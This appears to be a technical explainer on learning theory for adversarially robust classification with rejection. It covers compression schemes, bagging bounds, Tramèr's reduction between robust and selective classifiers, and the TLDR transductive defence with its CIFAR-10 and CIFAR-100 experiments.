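For a suitable W, the classifiers in the pool can be weighted so that those wrong at any given training input have at most a quarter of the total weight. The compression map cannot pass on these weights directly, so it starts from equal weights and repeatedly picks the training example on which the current weights do worst, then reduces the weight of the classifiers that are wrong on it. After order d log d rounds, the average of all the weights used gives a vote that is correct on the whole sample. The compression map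 keeps the examples it picked so that the reconstruction map can repeat the same updates.

The procedure for finding W starts with W empty and all the weight on one classifier that fits the sample. In each round, it moves weight towards classifiers that come earlier in their cells, as far as a small error allowance permits. It stops if the classifiers in the pool hold at least a quarter of the weight, or if one last batch of inputs brings them to that level. Otherwise it adds order d log d inputs that split the cells further. Each round that adds inputs raises the entropy of the cell weights, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, by more than 1/128 of a bit. The entropy cannot exceed d log₂(|W| + 1), so the procedure ends after order d log d rounds.

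Cai and colleagues at Google report that a multi-agent AI system running on the model Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof after receiving the conjecture without hints. The system first found a scheme of order d¹⁶, up to logarithmic factors, and improved it in several steps, at a total cost of about $344. The researchers then simplified the proof and take responsibility for its correctness.

The result changes risk bounds little at realistic sample sizes. Freund had already used boosting to build schemes that keep order d log m examples. With all constants set to one and d = 10, the new scheme is smaller only if m exceeds about 10³³. The constants in the proof are also so large that the scheme may keep more than two billion examples even for d = 1. The result is important theoretically because the scheme's size is polynomial in d and does not grow with m.

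### Does it transfer to the robust loss?

If the classifier cannot reject, we can apply the new scheme to the enlarged sample and use extra bits to record the selected perturbations. When each perturbation set has at most u elements, this gives a robust scheme of size of order d² log² d log u.

With rejection, a perturbed point has two acceptable answers, so an ordinary scheme for labels does not apply. But Cai and colleagues' scheme can be transferred to this setting because it rebuilds a weighted vote over members of the class. If H is finite, as they assume before extending their result, the scheme can be applied to the loss class T(H), with the triples from the sample as inputs and "no error" as the correct label for each. This gives weights on members of H such that, on every triple, the members that err hold less than half of the weight. If the weighted vote outputs a label only when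 more than half of the weight supports it, and rejects otherwise, it has no robust error with rejection on the sample.

Most of the triples the scheme selects do not need extra bits. Adding inputs to W only splits cells, and the first classifier in a cell is still first in whichever part it falls into, so the pool never loses a member. The scheme can therefore keep the training examples that the triples in W came from, and the reconstruction map can use all of those examples' triples. Only the examples that set the weights need extra bits, and there are about v log(vu) of these examples, ignoring constants.

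This transfer still requires finite perturbation sets. With infinite sets, the enlarged pool may be infinite, and no fixed number of bits can identify the perturbed points used to set the weights. For finite sets, the earlier scheme, of order v ln(mu), is usually smaller. With all constants set to one, v = 10, u = 1,000 and m = 100,000, the earlier scheme keeps about 184 examples, while the new scheme keeps about 1,100 for W alone.

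Bagging gives a better general scheme for infinite perturbation sets. After 240v − 1 examples, the exact vote has an average risk of at most 1/4 under any weighting of the sample. As with the learner that follows the arrows, slightly more than 8 ln m such votes can then form a majority that is correct on every training example. The scheme keeps about 1,920 v ln m examples and does not involve v*. For v = 5, a risk bound of 10% requires about 29 million training examples with this scheme and five billion with the older one. The direct bound for bagging requires only about a thousandth of the 29 million.

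### Bounds that use the sample in hand

The bagging bound depends on v regardless of the data, while a compression bound depends on how many examples the scheme keeps. For pairs of cut points on the line, v is 3, so the direct bagging bound at m = 100,000 is about 1.6%. The scheme that keeps only the smallest positive example has a bound of 0.015% on the same data.

The difference matters most when v is very large or unknown, as it is for neural networks. Suppose someone trains three networks on 20 examples each from a sample of 100,000, and their vote has zero robust loss with rejection on the whole sample. The compression bound then limits the risk to 0.69%, even if v exceeds the sample size. If the size of the compressed set was not fixed beforehand, we can divide δ among all possible sizes, which raises the bound only to 0.70%. Whether so few examples are enough to reach zero loss depends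 on the data, but the user can check this by training the networks and measuring their loss on the sample.

Compression also requires less of training. The bagging theorem assumes that RERM succeeds on every subsample. A compression scheme can use any deterministic training rule, including deterministic adversarial training, and only the final vote must pass the check on the sample. That check must still cover every point of U(x), which is intractable for most networks.

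A user who wants a bound for one finished classifier can more simply set aside some examples for testing. If a classifier makes no robust error on 1,000 examples that played no part in its training, its risk is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, whatever its VC dimension. Compression is useful when data are too scarce for this, because nearly all the training examples can also serve as test examples.

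## Can an ordinary robust classifier be turned into one that rejects?

The compression and bagging bounds for the robust loss with rejection come from learning within a class of selective classifiers. A learner can also train an ordinary classifier, which always gives a label, and add the option to reject afterwards. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that an ordinary classifier robust to perturbations of size r/2 can be turned into a selective classifier robust with rejection to perturbations of size r. The converse also holds, so rejection at most doubles the perturbation size that a learner can handle.

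### Rejecting near the decision boundary

Let f be an ordinary classifier. The new classifier g rejects an input z if f gives a different label from f(z) anywhere within distance r/2 of z. Otherwise g outputs f(z).

Suppose f gives the correct label y at every point within r/2 of a clean input x. Then f gives no second label near x, so g outputs y. Now let the adversary move x to a point z at distance at most r. The midpoint w of x and z lies within r/2 of both, so f(w) = y. If g accepts z, then f gives the same label at every point within r/2 of z, including w, so that label is y. Therefore g outputs y or rejects at z, and it has no robust error on this example.

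In the example with inputs at −1 and +1 and radius 1.5, a threshold at 0 correctly classifies every point within 0.75 of either input. The new classifier rejects between −0.75 and 0.75 and has zero risk.

The rule g labels a clean input x correctly only if f is correct throughout the neighbourhood of x. So g has a robust error on a pair exactly when it rejects or mislabels the clean input. Its robust risk at radius r therefore equals the ordinary robust risk of f at r/2, and anyone who can compute g can measure this risk on clean test data, without attacking g.

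The conversion lowers accuracy on clean inputs, as Tramèr points out. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests adversarially trained image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's most robust network on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and withstands AutoAttack on 75.28% at radius 8/255. An exact version of g built from this network would be robust with rejection at 16/255, but it would label at most 75.28% of clean images correctly.

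Tramèr states the theorem for an arbitrary metric, but the proof needs a midpoint between inputs, which does not exist under some metrics. Suppose there are only two inputs, one positive and one negative, a distance r apart. A classifier that labels both correctly is robust at r/2, because the inputs are more than r/2 apart. At radius r the adversary can turn either input into the other, so no selective classifier has zero risk. A midpoint always exists when the distance comes from a norm. It also exists for images whose colour values change in whole steps, if the most the adversary may change each value is an even number of steps.

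The proof requires only that the adversary's change can be split into two smaller ones, so it also applies to some attacks that no metric describes. The paper does not include this extension. For example, a rectangular sticker on an image can be applied in two halves, so a classifier that withstands every sticker of half the size yields a selective classifier that withstands the whole sticker.

The two radii can also differ. If f is correct within distance a of the clean input and g rejects within distance b of f's decision boundary, with b at most a, the same argument shows that g is protected up to a + b and still answers correctly after any move of up to a − b. To reach radius r without rejecting moves of up to αr, f must be correct within (1 + α)r/2. Chen and colleagues' objection to free rejection requires this trade-off, which agrees with the gap of (1 + α)r on the line.

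### From a rejecting classifier back to an ordinary one

For the converse, let g be any selective classifier, and define an ordinary classifier f from it. Wherever g accepts, f outputs g's label. Where g rejects an input z, f searches within distance r/2 of z for a point that g accepts, and outputs g's label for that point. If there is no such point, f outputs an arbitrary label.

Suppose g has no robust error with rejection on (x, y) at radius r, and the adversary moves x to a point z at most r/2 away. If g accepts z, it labels z as y. If g rejects z, the search must succeed, because x is within r/2 of z and g accepts x. The point it finds is within r/2 of z, so by the triangle inequality it is within r of x, and g labels it y. This direction preserves accuracy on clean inputs and works in any metric.

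Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can also correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message, because its valid messages are far enough apart.

For a neural network, searching a neighbourhood for an accepted point is a non-convex optimisation problem that is intractable in general, and f has to solve it for each input that g rejects. The first construction has a similar problem, since g has to check that no point near its input gets a different label. Tramèr leaves open whether an efficient reduction exists but considers one implausible with this approach.

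A certified classifier can approximate the first construction efficiently. It has a procedure for proving that the label is constant within a given distance of the input. The selective classifier answers if the proof succeeds and rejects otherwise. Because the procedure may fail even when the label is constant, this version can reject too often, but it keeps the protection against wrong answers. It also removes the verification problem that arises with compression bounds, because checking a training example only requires running the procedure on the clean input.

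Classifiers produced by this reduction currently have a high rejection rate. Tramèr cites a classifier with a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at radius 4/255, which the reduction turns into a classifier with rejection that has the same accuracy at 8/255. A detector that other researchers designed directly for 8/255 reached 37%. At 16/255, the reduction gave 33% and the directly designed detector 32%, so designing for rejection from the start had not improved on the reduction.

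The converse can also be used to check published claims. Tramèr surveyed 14 methods for detecting adversarial examples and found that the claims for 12 of them implied the existence of ordinary classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector was claimed to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. This implies an ordinary classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier had 30% at that distance. Most of the papers had tested only attacks that did not adapt to the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of the methods.

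### A bound without rejecting functions

Neither construction uses additional training data, because each changes only how a trained classifier makes predictions. A risk bound for ordinary robust learning at radius r/2 is therefore also a bound for learning with rejection at radius r. The bound depends on the VC dimension d of the ordinary classifiers and does not involve a class of rejecting functions, the loss class T(H) or its dual dimension. There is also no need to compress anything in the rejecting class.

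With bagging, this gives a sample size of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. For linear classifiers in ten dimensions, d is 11, and about 56,000 examples give a risk bound of 10%, using the constants worked out earlier for bagging. Bagging selective classifiers whose labelling and rejecting functions are both linear requires about 670,000 examples for the same bound, if we use the upper limit of 134 for v. For thresholds on the line with m = 100,000, the bound falls from 1.6% to 0.56%.

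Compression bounds also apply to the selective classifier. The earlier risk bound of 0.37% for the support vector machine with finite perturbation sets holds for its selective version at twice the radius, if the adversary's moves have midpoints.

The reduction requires the class of ordinary classifiers to contain one with zero robust risk at radius r/2, while learning within a class H of selective classifiers requires H to contain one with zero robust risk with rejection at radius r. If either kind of classifier exists, Tramèr's constructions give the other, provided that midpoints exist, but the result may lie outside the class that the learner uses.

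For thresholds and pairs of cut points on the line, both assumptions hold exactly when the gap is wider than r. With more limited classes, one assumption can hold without the other. If the only rejecting function in H never rejects and the gap's width is between r and 2r, H has no classifier with zero risk, but there is still a threshold robust at r/2. Now suppose that the only labelling function is a threshold at 0.9, the inputs are at −1 and +1, and the radius is 1.5. The threshold isn't robust at 0.75, since the adversary can move the positive input to 0.25. But H has a member with zero risk if its rejecting functions include one that rejects everything strictly between −1 and +1.

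Learning within a class of selective classifiers also works for every perturbation map, even those whose moves cannot be split in two. The reduction requires fewer samples when the adversary changes inputs by a bounded distance and the ordinary class is rich enough.

The converse limits what any learner can gain from rejection. Reaching a given risk with rejection at radius r requires at least as many examples as reaching it without rejection at radius r/2. Tramèr uses this to extend several impossibility results to detectors, including a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that some robust learning problems require more data than their non-robust versions. For the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, the paper mistakenly concludes that a lower bound for classifiers at distance ε holds for detectors at ε/2, when the theorem gives 2ε. Results about computation time do not carry over, since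 the constructed classifier may be slow.

### When the learner also sees the test inputs

Palumbo and colleagues' main theorem is about transductive learning, in which the learner receives the unlabelled test inputs along with the training sample and has to label only those test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues studied this setting for arbitrary test inputs. Palumbo and colleagues' theorem assumes n training examples and n test inputs, and the adversary may have moved each test input by up to r before the learner sees it. The learner makes an error if it mislabels a test input or rejects one that the adversary did not move.

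Let H now be a class of ordinary classifiers, and suppose that one of them has zero ordinary robust risk at radius 2r/3. The learner constructs a set of selective classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in this set errs on at most a share

(VC(H) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n

of the test inputs, however the adversary moved them. With a VC dimension of 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 1.5%.

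The proof uses a point q one third of the way from the clean test input x to the perturbed input z, which is within r/3 of x and within 2r/3 of z. It also uses a classifier h in H that fits the training sample and gives a single label throughout the r/3 neighbourhood of q. The proof then turns h into a selective classifier that rejects any input within r/3 of h's decision boundary.

If the selective classifier accepts z, then h also gives a single label throughout the r/3 neighbourhood of z. The neighbourhoods of q and z meet because q and z are at most 2r/3 apart, so h gives q and z the same label. It also gives x that label, since x is in the neighbourhood of q. The answer at z is therefore wrong only if h mislabels the clean input x. If the adversary did not change the input, then z = q = x, and the selective classifier accepts it.

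The remaining step is to bound how many clean test inputs h can mislabel. Palumbo and colleagues do this with a theorem by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, but the ordinary uniform-convergence argument, applied to the 2n clean inputs, also gives the bound.

A suitable h exists under the assumption at 2r/3, but the learner is given z and not q, which could be anywhere within 2r/3 of z. It therefore looks for a classifier that gives a single label within r/3 of every possible q, and so everywhere within r of z. Palumbo and colleagues can guarantee that such a classifier exists if some member of H has zero robust risk at radius 2r, which is also the condition for transductive learning without rejection. Under the weaker assumption at 2r/3, the set of admissible classifiers may be empty, in which case there is no bound.

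With this search, the selective version also accepts every test input, because z itself is one of the possible positions of q, so any classifier that passes gives a single label near z. Rejection helps only through an exception in the construction. If exactly one classifier is correct within r/3 of every training input and fits some possible positions of the intermediate points, the learner may use it, because the true positions are among the possible ones.

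Palumbo and colleagues illustrate the exception with the inputs at −1 and +1, moves of less than 1.5, and thresholds only at whole numbers. Once the training sample contains both inputs, only the threshold at 0 is correct within 0.5 of each. Rejecting within 0.5 of that threshold avoids all errors, whereas without rejection the adversary can still force an error rate near one half. The exception would not apply if thresholds could lie anywhere, because many would then fit the training sample. The adversary would leave the set empty by moving a single test input to 0.

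When the theorem appeared, its linear dependence on VC(H) was an advantage, since the known bounds for learning without test inputs could be exponential. Bagging at radius r/2 followed by Tramèr's reduction now also has a linear bound. It requires a weaker assumption, needs no test inputs and always returns a classifier. The transductive bound still has much smaller constants. For the 1.5% example, the bagging bound is about 51%.

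### Experiments on image classifiers

The theorem led Palumbo and colleagues to a practical method called TLDR (Transductive Learning Defense with Rejection). Their experiments test this method, not their compression construction.

TLDR trains a network adversarially on the labelled training images and the unlabelled test images, using the network's own predictions as labels for the test images. It then rejects an image if projected gradient descent (PGD) finds a differently labelled point within r/4 of it. Unlike a certificate, PGD can miss such a point, and TLDR then accepts an image it should reject. Each new batch of test images requires retraining the network.

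The adversary in these tests does not have the final network. It trains its own copies of the defence on perturbed test images, looks for perturbations that make the copies misclassify an image without rejecting it, and repeats this ten times. It leaves an image unchanged if that seems more likely to cause an error. This attack extends an existing one, GMSA, to classifiers that reject.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, TLDR with a large network (WideResNet-28-10) reached a robust accuracy of 81.6% and rejected 11.1% of the images under attack. The best ordinary classifier in the comparison reached 71.1%. With the same network and radius on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, TLDR reached 57.9% and rejected 17.1% of the images under attack, while the best ordinary classifier reached 42.7%. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, ResNet-20, for which the paper also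 reports results for simpler versions of the method.

| Training and rejection | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | AutoAttack on the final network | 44.8% |
| Adversarial training, with rejection | PGD on the final network | 63.4% |
| Neither test images nor rejection | through copies | 51.6% |
| Test images, no rejection | through copies | 51.6% |
| Rejection, no test images | through copies | 72.5% |
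| Both (TLDR) | through copies | 73.9% |

Rejection accounts for most of the improvement. Training on the test images adds 1.4 percentage points when the network can reject and nothing when it cannot. On MNIST, this training lowers the rejecting network's accuracy from 97.5% to 96.7%. It is therefore unlikely to explain much of TLDR's 10.5-point lead over the rejection-only baseline. Most of that lead probably comes from the difference in attacks, because adversarial training with rejection scores 63.4% when the adversary has the final network and 72.5% when it must use copies. The baseline is uncertain, since the paper also reports 45.8% for an adversarially trained network with rejection under the same PGD attack.

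Palumbo and colleagues also tested Tramèr's reduction without test images. They trained networks at 4/255, then compared their ordinary robust accuracy at that radius with their robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255. The two accuracies were nearly equal, as the exact reduction predicts. They were both 56.4% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 60.2% and 60.1% for the larger network, and both 30.7% on CIFAR-100. However, the stated rejection radius of r/4 is half of what the reduction prescribes, and for a network robust at r/2, it guarantees protection only up to 3r/4. Between 3r/4 and r, the figures depend on the strength of the attack.

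Results on the ordinary benchmark have changed little since then. In July 2026, Bunzel found that the best RobustBench entries at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100, and that the newest entry dated from 2024. TLDR's figures are higher, but its task is easier because rejecting a perturbed image is not an error and the adversary does not have the final network. By Tramèr's reduction, it is fairer to compare a classifier that rejects at 8/255 with an ordinary one at 4/255. The best ordinary classifier at 4/255 that Tramèr cites for CIFAR-10, trained without external data, already had a robust accuracy of about 79%.
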